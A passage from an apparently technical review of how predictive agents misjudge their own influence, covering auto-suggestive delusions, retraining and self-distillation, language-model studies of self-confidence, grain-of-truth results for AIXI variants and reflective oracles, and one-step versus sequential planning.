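which is the true effect of its own action. For the two doors, retraining changes the forecast of success from 0.74 to 0.5. Nobody has to tell the predictor what the expert saw. It is enough that the hidden fact varies from game to game independently of the predictor's choice, and that the predictor finds out what happened.

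An experiment tested this on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn until all of them match a secret code. Ten settings in the code never change, and the other five vary from game to game. An expert player knows the whole code and flips only the switches that are wrong, so none of its games takes more than 15 moves. A predictor can infer the ten fixed settings from records of these games, but not the five that vary.

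In the records, every switch that the expert has flipped is in the right position, so a predictor that has flipped some of the last five switches at random predicts that those are right too. Douglas and colleagues illustrate the error with a smaller padlock that has three unknown switches. After flipping the three in turn, the predictor has tried only four of the eight possible combinations, yet it predicts with near certainty that the lock will open.

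Their delusion measure compares the model's probabilities for the lock opening with the true ones. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p · log(p/q)

which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. The predictor was a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with three layers. After training on the expert's games, it scored 1.3863. For a sense of scale, this is the natural logarithm of 4, which is the divergence for a predictor that is certain of an event whose true probability is one in four. Douglas and colleagues then let the model play, marked its unsuccessful games as failures, and trained it on the results. The measure fell to 0.1773, about an eighth of its earlier value.

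Retraining hardly changed the model's play, and it opened the lock in 16.3 per cent of games before and 17.1 per cent afterwards. A player who flips each of the last five switches at most once sees no more than 6 of their 32 combinations, and so cannot open the lock more than about 19 per cent of the time. Both results are just below this limit, so the retrained model seems to have estimated its chances more accurately without becoming much more likely to go back and try other combinations. The expert's records were still valuable, since a model trained only on random play opened the lock in 0.05 per cent of games. Douglas and colleagues therefore recommend learning the structure of a task from experts first and removing the delusion afterwards, which takes less data.

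They also prove a theorem about repeated retraining. In each round the agent plays, keeps the games that succeeded, and learns to imitate them:

πₖ₊₁(a | s) = P(a | s, success), for games played with πₖ

The theorem states that these policies converge on an optimal one. It assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed starting state and a fixed number of steps. The reward must be either success or failure and depend only on the final state and action. The first policy must give every action some probability in every state, and the probabilities in each round must be learned exactly, as if from unlimited data.

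With a single step, the theorem reduces to a short formula:

πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) · P(success | a)ᵏ

Suppose one action succeeds 80 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. Each round doubles the odds that the agent takes the better action. If the agent starts by taking that action 1 per cent of the time, it will do so 56 per cent of the time after seven rounds and 98 per cent after twelve. If the starting probability is zero, it stays at zero.

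This theorem concerns predictor-policy incoherence, in which an agent misjudges its own later play. It does not show that repeated retraining removes auto-suggestive delusions, because the agent in it sees the whole state and so has no hidden fact to be deluded about. The argument that retraining removes these delusions depends on the pair of formulas for Q. Douglas and colleagues argue that the formulas extend to games with many steps, but acknowledge that they have treated hidden facts formally only in the single-step case.

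Retraining also works only if the records show what really happened. Ortega and colleagues imagine a language model whose text goes back into its training data as if people had written it. Retraining on that data would confirm the model's mistaken guesses, because nothing in the data contradicts them. If half the recorded two-door games are the expert's and half are the predictor's own, and the records don't show who was playing, the best forecast of success is 0.62, which is too low for the expert and too high for the predictor.

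### Giving the predictor the expert's inputs

These remedies are necessary only when the expert saw something that the predictor doesn't see. Suppose the two-door expert has a clue that points to the right door 90 per cent of the time, and always follows it. If the predictor sees the same clue, and it points to door 1, the predictor assigns a probability of 0.9 to door 1 being right. After it chooses door 1, the probability is still 0.9, because the choice adds nothing to the clue. The predictor could still be wrong, but it has no delusion, because its confidence comes from the clue, which is informative.

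The delusion arises only when a predictor assigns probabilities to actions but doesn't see everything the expert acted on. Modelling more of the boundary can therefore make an agent worse, if the designer adds actions to an environment model but leaves out what the expert saw. The harm can shrink even if some of the expert's inputs are still missing. Ortega and colleagues note that in many domains the observations reveal so much about the task that conditioning and intervening give nearly the same answer.

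Developers now create the same gap deliberately when they train language models. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes on-policy self-distillation, in which one model serves as both student and teacher. The student writes an answer from the problem alone, while the teacher also has extra information in its prompt, such as a reference solution. The teacher gives its own probabilities for each next word of the student's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. As in counterfactual teaching, a better-informed party comments on a history that the learner produced. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) points out that a teacher with no reference and otherwise identical settings would agree with the student exactly, so at the start the student can learn only from the extra information.

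Such a student avoids the delusion but may learn nothing. In a proof in *PAST* (2026), a correct answer is any string of T binary digits that are all the same. The student writes random digits, so it succeeds with probability 2/2ᵀ, or about 0.2 per cent when T is 10. The teacher has seen the last digit of the student's answer and recommends that digit at every position, so following its advice would always produce a correct answer. But at each position the student cannot predict the last digit, so the teacher's advice averages out to writing 0 or 1 with equal probability, which the student was already doing.

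If the student had instead imitated the teacher's finished answers, it would have learned to pick the first digit at random and repeat it, and it would always have succeeded. The student can safely use its own first digit as a guide to the rest here, because the digits only have to match each other and no hidden fact determines which digit is right. Imitating a better-informed teacher's finished work is dangerous when the outcome depends on what the teacher knew.

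*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, proposes a rule for choosing what extra information to give the teacher. The information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see in use, and harmful if the student can only presuppose or memorise it. By this rule, it is safe to tell the teacher which door is right in a long two-door game, because the student can work that out from the signals. It is not safe to tell the teacher what is in the box in the one-shot game.

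### Tests on language models

The padlock model was tiny compared with typical language models, and its designers built the hidden fact into the game. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test large models for similar behaviour, but none isolates the mechanism as cleanly.

A model sometimes acts as though it had the expert's inputs when it does not. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions about images without supplying them. The questions covered 20 categories, and the models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described details of the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60 per cent of the time. With extra instructions common in evaluations, the rate for most models rose to between 90 and 100 per cent.

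People who answer questions about a picture have normally seen it, so a predictor of their answers has good reason to continue as if it had seen the picture too. Models scored lower when the researchers told them there was no image and asked them to guess, which fits this explanation. But the study does not establish that a model treats the first detail it invents as evidence for the next, which an auto-suggestive delusion requires.

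In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment closer to the two-door example. They asked models which of two numbers was a city's latitude, and measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it gave the two answers. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing it with "xx". Some versions also included advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy.

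A model's own answer gives it no new evidence about a city's latitude, so seeing that answer should change nothing. In Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, seeing the first answer raised confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, a model that was 75 per cent sure and mistook its own answer for one from an independent, equally reliable source would become 90 per cent sure. Across all versions of the question, Gemma changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the first answer, these rates were 85.0 and 39.2 per cent.

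Simple copying does not explain this. In a task where the model had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model then corrected the answer 74.5 per cent of the time, so it was evidently still using the question. General resistance to changing its answer does not explain the result either, because when its own answer was hidden, the model moved 2.58 times as far in response to opposing advice as Bayes' rule would allow. The apparent auto-suggestive delusion therefore coexists with a separate error in the opposite direction, overreaction to opposing advice, and the two may partly mask each other in ordinary conversation.

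Another test looks for beliefs that grow stronger without new evidence. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well a model's belief before reasoning predicts the change in that belief afterwards. An ideal Bayesian's starting belief should not predict the change, because if you can foresee that you will become more confident, you should be more confident already. The score would catch some auto-suggestive delusions and miss others. If a two-door predictor always picks the door it thinks is more likely, a starting belief of 0.6 in door 1 predictably rises to 0.93. If it samples the door from its own forecast, it sometimes picks door 2 and becomes more confident in that door instead, so the changes average out to zero even though each individual belief is still wrong.

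Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how a model's past mistakes affect its later work. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. To separate the effect of errors from that of a long history, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as errors increased. Sinha and colleagues report the same weakness in more realistic tests of language-model agents, including one that simulates online shopping.

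The dictionary is in the prompt, so no fact about the task is hidden. The errors are evidence about the writer, since someone who has filled a page with wrong sums is more likely to get the next one wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the model drifts towards a personality that makes errors. Difficulty also seems to matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models from one of the same families can keep a written count that goes up by one each time, in conditions where the running sum fails.

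The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own attempts, may have made these models less prone to continue a text in the most likely way, much as retraining did for the padlock predictor. The models also worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers. For models that do not reason this way, deleting the earlier turns from the prompt helped, but asking them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

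Reasoning at length may not stop a model from favoring its earlier answer when it has nothing to check that answer against. Kumaran and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was also more likely to keep its answer about a city's latitude when it could see that answer. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they do not establish why their results differ. One plausible reason is that a model can recompute a sum from the dictionary in front of it, but for the latitude it has only its memory and its earlier answer.

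## Whether a predictor can learn a history that contains its own choices

An imitating predictor wrongly treats its own actions as evidence because all its hypotheses attribute those actions to a better-informed expert. If it also had the hypothesis that someone without the expert's knowledge was choosing the actions, it could learn from experience which hypothesis was right.

Suppose that in the two-door game the predictor gives equal weight to two hypotheses: the expert is choosing, or a blind chooser is picking each door half the time. Both give each door a probability of 1/2, so the choice of a door shifts no weight between them. But the expert hypothesis puts the probability of a reported success at 0.74 and the blind hypothesis puts it at 0.5, so the predictor starts with a forecast of 0.62. If it then plays 20 separate games and the signal reports success in ten of them, the odds on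 the expert hypothesis become

(0.74 × 0.26)¹⁰ / (0.5 × 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 0.07

The predicted probability of success falls to about 0.52, while the true probability is 0.5. Most of the predictor's delusion is gone, even though it conditioned on its own actions throughout.

It could do so because its prior gave some weight to the process that was really generating the history. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. If υ is the true distribution over histories, a predictor ρ has a grain of truth when some constant c above zero satisfies

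ρ(h) ≥ c · υ(h) for every history h

If a correct hypothesis has starting weight w, then c = w. Meulemans and colleagues show that the convergence theorem for AIXI's mixture then applies to the agent's own actions as well as its percepts, with a total expected error of at most log(1/w). In the two-door example, w is 1/2, so not knowing at the start who was choosing adds at most one bit to the predictor's total expected error.

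### Why maximising takes an agent outside its own hypotheses

An agent that consults its predictor and then takes the best action is harder to include among the hypotheses than a blind chooser, because its policy depends on the predictor and the predictor depends on the hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues point out that changing such an agent's prior can change the truth it has to learn. An ordinary environment stays the same whatever the agent believes.

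Kalai and Lehrer posed the problem in 1993 for players who repeat a game and try to predict one another. They proved that players whose beliefs contain a grain of truth come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others. But a grain of truth requires each player's hypotheses to include the strategies that the other players will adopt. Suppose player 1's best reply is missing from player 2's list of hypotheses. Adding it changes player 2's predictions and perhaps player 2's best reply, which may be missing from player 1's list. Adding that reply can change player 1's best reply again, and so on.

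Some small classes of strategies contain their own best replies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Kalai and Lehrer in which two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma. Each player assumes that the other will cooperate for some number of rounds, possibly forever, and will defect forever after that or once anyone has defected. Against an opponent who will cooperate for ten rounds, the best reply is to cooperate for nine and defect from the tenth onwards, which is a strategy in the same class. The best reply stays in the class for any prior over the number of rounds. However, both players must know the game, and the class leaves out almost everything else a player might do.

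The class of all computable hypotheses is far larger, but it does not include the agent. A universal predictor averages over every distribution that a program can approximate from below, which means that the program's estimate of each probability only rises towards the true value, and nobody can tell how much further it will rise. The average is also such a distribution, so the universal predictor belongs to its own hypothesis class.

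An agent that maximises over this predictor does not belong to the class. To choose between two actions, it must compare their expected rewards, which depend on conditional probabilities such as ρ(h a e) / ρ(h a). Further computation can raise the numerator or the denominator, so the estimate can move either way. If the current estimates for two actions are 0.61 and 0.60, their order may still reverse, and a program that runs until the order is settled may never halt.

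Meulemans and colleagues cite proofs that AIXI falls outside its own class for this reason. Even an agent that only has to come within a fixed margin of the best choice is merely limit-computable, which means that a program's guesses at its actions eventually stop changing, but there is no way to tell when they have. AIXI's exact choices are even harder to compute.

AIXI doesn't predict its own actions, so it loses its grain of truth only when its environment contains something as hard to compute as itself, such as another AIXI. An agent that also predicts its own actions can lose its grain of truth in any environment, because the history it predicts includes the actions its policy chooses.

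### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter examined what happens if an agent uses a universal predictor over whole histories anyway. Their joint AIXI averages over all distributions νᵢ that a program can approximate from below, without distinguishing actions from percepts:

ξ(h) = Σᵢ wᵢ νᵢ(h)

It then extracts an environment model by conditioning:

ξ(e | h a) = Σᵢ wᵢ(h a) · νᵢ(e | h a), where wᵢ(h a) = wᵢ νᵢ(h a) / ξ(h a)

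Joint AIXI takes the actions with the highest expected reward under this model. It plans with the same formula as AIXI, but its weights depend on νᵢ(h a), which includes the probability each hypothesis assigned to the agent's actions.

This predictor was tested on the copying environment, in which every percept repeats the action before it. If that environment has a weight of 1/1,000 in AIXI's mixture, the mixture gives the whole sequence of correct percepts a probability of at least 1/1,000, however long the history is and whatever actions it contains.

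Joint AIXI's predictor has no such floor. Using a theorem that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011, Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability the predictor gives the correct percept falls short of 1 by at least a fixed margin infinitely often. If that probability were 0.9 each time, the product would fall to 0.35 after ten such steps and to about 0.00003 after a hundred. So joint AIXI's environment model does not dominate AIXI's mixture, because its probability does not always stay above some fixed fraction of the mixture's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that the mixture does not dominate joint AIXI's model either, since a predictor that learns from actions should sometimes do better.

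The theorem depends on the actions being incomputable. If a program generated them, a slightly longer program would generate the whole history, and that program would be one of the predictor's hypotheses. When the actions are incomputable, none of the predictor's hypotheses fits the whole history, even though half of it follows a simple rule.

The same hypotheses perform better if the agent averages them differently. Wyeth and Hutter mention a second mixture that removes each hypothesis's action probabilities before averaging, so hypotheses gain or lose weight only by how well they predict percepts. Each hypothesis can still treat an action as evidence. This mixture dominates both AIXI's and joint AIXI's. The failure therefore comes from letting actions change the weights, and the agent can avoid it without giving up any hypothesis.

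Normalising the predictor also helps. A universal mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one, because some of its programs stop producing output. Normalisation divides each probability by the total so that they add up to one. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, including the copying environment, whatever actions the agent takes.

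Together, the two theorems show why the unnormalised predictor fails on the bad sequences. After normalisation, the correct percept's probability approaches 1, so the incorrect percept's probability becomes negligible beside it. The unnormalised predictor's shortfall therefore comes from hypotheses on which no further percept arrives. Meulemans and colleagues suggest interpreting this missing probability as the chance that the universe, with the agent in it, ceases to exist. On this reading, the predictor learns which percept will come next if one does, but repeatedly assigns a non-negligible probability to the history ending.

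The negative theorem does not show that joint AIXI is deluded about its influence, because an adversary chooses the actions in the theorem, whereas a deployed joint AIXI would choose its own. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case because they know of no useful guarantee about the agent's actions. They say that joint AIXI may never produce the bad sequences, and that nobody knows whether it behaves well in reasonable environments. The positive theorem also gives no rate of learning, and they doubt that it extends to stochastic environments.

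### How a reflective oracle restores the grain of truth

The agent could regain its grain of truth if its hypotheses included programs as powerful as itself. Computer scientists often study incomputable questions by giving programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. An ordinary oracle only answers questions about programs that cannot consult it, so it does not cover an agent that uses it, and the same problem recurs.

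A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a program T, given an input x, outputs 1 with probability above a threshold p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. Wyeth and colleagues describe a program that asks the oracle whether it is more likely than not to output 1, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. The oracle can be consistent only by answering yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the case in which the rules allow a random answer.

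A program can use such an oracle to estimate any probability to any precision. It first checks whether the probability is above 1/2, then checks 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. Ten queries narrow the range to less than a thousandth. The oracle also assigns the probability left over when a program might never halt. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle's answers will match some probability between 0.3 and 0.5 for output 1, with the remainder assigned to output 0. The completed probabilities add up to one, which removes the shortfall that causes problems for joint AIXI.

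The agent can now also compare its actions. Suppose that actions a and b have values Q(a) and Q(b) between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(1 + Q(a) − Q(b)) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. If a is worth 0.61 and b is worth 0.60, the probability is 0.505 and the answer is yes. If the two are worth exactly the same, the answer may be random, but then either action is optimal. The step that took AIXI out of its hypothesis class now takes one question, so a program with the oracle can carry out the agent's whole policy.

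In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that a class of environments built this way contains Bayesian agents that reason about the same class. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, say that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because its convergence result was for a different kind of agent. Their 2025 proof shows that Bayesian players who know the game and play it repeatedly come close to a Nash equilibrium. Players who don't know the game also do so if they use Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acting as if it were true.

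Matching pennies shows how prediction can work between rivals. Each player shows heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match, the second if they differ. If the oracle made the second player more likely to show heads, the first would show heads every time, and the second would then do better with tails. The only consistent answer is that each shows heads half the time. Both players are then indifferent, so the oracle's random answers determine which side each shows. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising, because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise for its own sake.

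At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program can approximate the agent's behaviour better and better. No one has shown this for exact AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, but they consider it a serious limitation that the agent still has unlimited computing power.

The oracle also solves a coordination problem that real agents would have to solve for themselves. Suppose two drivers know each other's programs and each wants to keep to the same side of the road as the other. One consistent oracle has both keep left, and another has both keep right. If the drivers share an oracle, it already determines which side they keep to.

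### Separate models or a joint one

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own later actions instead of planning them. It keeps one mixture ξ over environments and another, ζ, over policies, and chooses

a = argmax Q(h, a), with ζ predicting its later actions and ξ predicting its percepts

If the policy mixture learns that the agent keeps choosing the best available action, it will predict that the agent will continue to do so, so looking one step ahead can come to resemble full planning. But the mixture is guaranteed to learn this only if its hypotheses include Self-AIXI's actual policy, a condition that Catt and colleagues assumed without proving.

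Wyeth and colleagues have since used reflective oracles to construct a suitable class of policies, and Meulemans and colleagues independently obtained a similar result. Meulemans and colleagues also show that Self-AIXI can have a grain of truth and still fail to converge on AIXI's choices, because another assumption in the original argument, about actions off Self-AIXI's usual path, does not always hold.

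A joint model seems more general than Self-AIXI's separate mixtures because it can also represent correlations between policy and environment. It is more general when no oracle is available, because a program may be able to approximate a joint distribution from below but not the percept probabilities derived from it. In that case, a mixture over separate environments contains no hypothesis that matches those probabilities.

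With a reflective oracle, a program can compute these percept probabilities directly. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth observes that the joint model and the separate pair then agree up to a constant factor, because the joint mixture splits into a policy and an environment that now belong to the separate classes and have positive weight there. In such an environment, percepts may depend on an action partly because the action is evidence, just as AIXI's mixture contains a mirror environment for games against a copy.

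The constant may be large. If the separate pair gives every history at least 2⁻⁵⁰ of the probability that the joint model gives it, the pair's total prediction loss can exceed the joint model's by at most 50 bits. Averaged over a million steps, that difference is negligible. But 50 bits is more than enough to change an agent's decision in a game it plays only once. So the choice between a joint model and a separate pair matters mainly in situations the agent has had little chance to learn about.

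### Mixtures over whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues argue for the joint model because of what it can infer early on. Their agent updates the weight of each universe λ twice at each step, once on its action and once on the percept:

w(λ | h a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)
w(λ | h a e) = w(λ | h a) · λ(e | h a) / ρ(e | h a)

AIXI performs only the second update. The first lets an agent learn about others from its own behaviour. Suppose two delivery robots of the same design are each about to meet a blocked aisle. In one possible universe, robots of this design turn left 90 per cent of the time, and in the other they turn right 90 per cent of the time. The first robot gives each universe a weight of 0.5. If it turns left, the weight on the left-turning universe rises to 0.9, and it expects its twin to turn left with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it modelled itself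 and its environment independently, the probability would stay at 0.5.

The inference is sound if the shared design determines which way both robots turn. If the first robot chose left for a reason its twin lacks, it has made the same error as the predictor at the two doors. It can correct the error later only if it gives some weight to a universe in which robots choose for such reasons.

Meulemans and colleagues measure how far a prior links a policy π to an environment ν by

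S = log [ w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

where λ is the universe in which the two interact. In the robot example, each design has a probability of 1/2 for each robot, but the universe in which both turn left also has a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/4. S is therefore one bit. The bound on total prediction error is one bit for the joint model, compared with two for the separate models. The joint model pays for this if the designs differ after all. It learns more slowly when it gave that possibility little weight, and may never learn if it gave it none.

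Meulemans and colleagues add that these bounds can be loose, and that two priors may make identical predictions even if they link policy and environment very differently. This fits with both their theorem that universal priors always link policy and environment, sometimes to an unlimited degree, and Wyeth's observation, because the theorem compares the weights of individual universes while Wyeth compares averages over universes.

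For the joint agent to have a grain of truth, the class of universes must include universes that contain that agent. Meulemans and colleagues construct such a class in two ways. The first adapts reflective oracles to whole universes. The second uses the reflective universal inductor, which they introduce as a universal predictor that averages over programs that can query the predictor itself. They prove that such an inductor exists but do not know whether it is unique.

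| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a program can ask about | Any program that may consult the oracle | The forecasts of one shared predictor |
| Probability that a program never answers | The oracle assigns it to possible answers | The predictor leaves it out |
| Priors of different agents | May differ | Must be the same |
| Questions per output symbol | Unlimited | A number that the program sets before asking |
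| Planning | Exact, with no limit on how far ahead | Approximate, looking further ahead over time |

The inductor is closer to machine learning, where agents consult a learned predictor instead of asking about arbitrary programs. The requirement that all agents have the same prior is more plausible for copies of one model than for agents from different developers.

### Agents that predict one another

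With either construction, several agents can share a world and learn to predict one another without an endless regress. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best or nearly the best reply to its own beliefs, and those beliefs closely match the probabilities of how play will continue. For any tolerance ε, there is a time after which this holds with probability greater than 1 − ε. When the agents have private observations, their beliefs may also be correlated through the history they share. For agents that use the inductor, the result requires them to plan further and further ahead, with shrinking errors.

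The guarantee has a large gap because the equilibrium is only subjective, so an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong forever. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents are uncertain about the rewards, any set of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For instance, an agent that wrongly believes any departure from its routine would be a catastrophe will never depart from it, and so will never learn otherwise.

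An agent with a joint model can also fall into this trap because it is deluded about its influence, even when it has much more than a grain of truth. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.999 to the true universe, in which it always follows its routine and earns 0.2 per step. It gives 0.0009 to a universe in which it leaves the routine half the time and then earns nothing, and 0.0001 to one in which it leaves the routine half the time and then earns 1 per step. When the agent considers leaving, it conditions on an action that has zero probability in the true universe. This rules out the true universe and leaves the other two with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The agent therefore expects 0.1 per step from leaving and stays with its routine, even if leaving would earn it 1.

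Deliberate exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can correct such beliefs. But random exploration may also disable the agent. Meulemans and colleagues note that the usual proofs of eventual optimality do not rule this out, since every policy counts as optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

Meulemans and colleagues see today's large sequence models as a practical counterpart of their ideal agents. A transformer trained on records of agents that predict one another forecasts directly, without simulating each agent's reasoning about the others. It also predicts actions and percepts in one stream. However, developers train these models on batches of separate episodes, whereas the ideal agent would update exact probabilities over a single unbroken history. Meulemans and colleagues consider it an open problem to make such training approximate the Bayesian ideal in a changing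 world.

The dependence of the truth on the agent's beliefs also matters in practice when the agent is retrained. Retraining the padlock predictor on its own games corrected its forecasts but hardly changed its play, so the new forecasts still fitted its later games. An agent that uses its forecasts to choose its actions may play differently after each round of retraining, in which case the records it learned from no longer describe how it plays.

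## What an agent expects of its own future actions

The value of an action usually depends on what the agent does next. Buying a piano, for example, is worthwhile only if the buyer will practise. An agent that mispredicts its own later actions can therefore misjudge its options even if it knows exactly how the world responds to everything it might do.

### Planning every step or only the next one

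Everitt and colleagues describe agents that plan all their actions up to the end of a fixed lifetime. If μ is the agent's model, the value of taking action a after history h is

V(h a) = Σₑ μ(e | h a) · [ r + V(h a e) ]

where V(h a e) is the value of the best action available at the next step, and so on to the last step. This sequential planner assumes that it will act well later, as AIXI does. Its model also assigns probabilities to its own actions, but it uses them only to work out what an action is evidence for, and never to forecast what it will do.

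The alternative is to choose only the next action and predict the rest. Wyeth and Meulemans and colleagues both study agents that do this. The agent takes the action with the highest Q(h, a), which as before combines the expected next reward with the discounted value of carrying on. But it calculates the value of carrying on as

V(h) = Σₐ ρ(a | h) · Q(h, a)

A sequential planner would use the highest Q here. The one-step planner instead averages Q over actions, weighting each action by its probability under the planner's self-model, ρ(a | h).

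A one-step planner still takes the distant future into account, because V counts all later rewards. Wyeth prefers this kind of planner because it does not assume that the agent will control its later actions. Meulemans and colleagues add that it is usually easier in practice to estimate the value of how an agent will actually behave than of perfect behavior. They also define intermediate agents, which choose the next k actions and predict everything after that.

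Sequential planners can also be wrong about their own later actions. Everitt and colleagues note that this happens when an agent always looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Suppose a prize is worth 1 on the first day and grows by 1 each day until the agent claims it, and the agent cares only about today and tomorrow. On day 1 it plans to claim the prize on day 2. On day 2 it prefers to wait until day 3, and the same delay recurs every day, so it never claims the prize. A fixed lifetime prevents this because the agent then judges a later choice by the same standard when planning it as when making it.

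Even a correct forecast of its own choices can lead a sequential planner to avoid information or pay to restrict itself. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or take it along with a second box that holds $1,000. A reliable forecaster has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Everitt and colleagues consider a version in which the agent may look inside the closed box first. An evidential agent refuses, because it knows that it will take both boxes once it has seen the contents. If the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty beforehand, looking is worth $501,000, while taking only the closed box unseen is worth nearly $1,000,000. In another version, a causal agent pays $300,000, before the forecaster decides, for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes, because it knows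 that it would otherwise take both.

Everitt and colleagues also distinguish agents that treat only their next action as evidence from agents that treat their whole plan as evidence. In their example, an agent may have the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats, and may later meet a kitten. It can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that treats its whole plan as evidence reasons that it would not pet the kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor, while an agent that treats only its next action as evidence sees the doctor. The distinction does not affect causal agents, because they do not treat their planned actions as evidence.

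### Sink or swim

Wyeth describes an agent that wants to move from one island to another. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. Let reaching the other island be worth 1, staying 0.6 and drowning 0.

A sequential planner reasons that it would choose to swim, so jumping in is worth 1, and it jumps. If a one-step planner expects to swim with probability p, jumping is worth

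p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

so it stays ashore if p is below 0.6. This is a mistake, because once in the water it would compare 1 for swimming with 0 for sinking, and swim. But as long as it stays ashore, it never finds this out.

More experience doesn't help. Suppose the agent faces this choice every day and its self-model contains three hypotheses. The true one, with weight 0.98, is that the agent never jumps but would swim if it did. The other two have weight 0.01 each. In both, the agent jumps half the time, but in one it then swims and in the other it sinks. When the agent conditions on jumping, only the two false hypotheses are left, with equal weight, so p is 0.5 and the agent stays. Each day ashore halves the weights of the false hypotheses relative to the true one, and after ten days the self-model assigns another day ashore a probability of about 0.99999. But the two false hypotheses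 still have equal weight, so p is still 0.5.

By then the self-model predicts almost perfectly what the agent will observe, and the environment model has no errors. The agent is still deluded about its influence, because jumping would take it to the other island. It is wrong only about itself, unlike the earlier agent that never left its routine, which was wrong about the world.

Small doubts also add up over a long plan. If the crossing takes ten strokes and the agent is 95 per cent sure of making each one, it expects to arrive with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599, so it does not jump. If it chose both the jump and the first stroke, it would have only nine strokes left to predict, and jumping would be worth 0.63. For a crossing of twenty strokes, it would have to choose the jump and the first eleven strokes to leave the same nine to predict.

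Wyeth finds this refusal more jarring than AIXI's reluctance to explore a world that may contain traps, because a designer could make the agent trust itself by having it plan sequentially. But that agent could no longer account for possible interference with its later actions.

### Predictor-policy incoherence

Douglas and colleagues identified a related error in predictors trained on other agents' behaviour. In their example game, the player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, and any other sequence that starts with a diamond loses. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they pick afterwards.

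Suppose a predictor learns from players who pick at random. To turn it into an agent, someone asks it which card a player is likely to pick in a game that the player goes on to win. Random players who open with a diamond win a quarter of the time, and those who open with a heart win half the time, so

P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

The agent therefore opens with a heart two times out of three. When it opens with a diamond, it then plays perfectly, because every winning game that starts with a diamond continues with diamonds. It wins two thirds of its games, though it could win all of them.

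The mistake resembles an auto-suggestive delusion, except that the hidden fact is who is playing. Most players in the training data who open with a diamond go on to lose, so the predictor treats that opening as a sign of a bad player. Douglas and colleagues call the error predictor-policy incoherence, and define the incoherence of a policy π as

κ(π) = Σₛ D( π(a | s, win) ‖ π(a | s) )

This is the sum over all situations s of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's choices in games it wins and its choices in general. For the random players, the opening contributes about 0.06, and each of the two choices after a run of diamonds contributes 0.69.

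When the agent retrains on its own winning games, the chance that it opens with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. The chance rises only because the agent samples its moves. If it always picked the more likely opening, it would play hearts forever and, like the agent on the shore, would never produce the evidence that could correct it.

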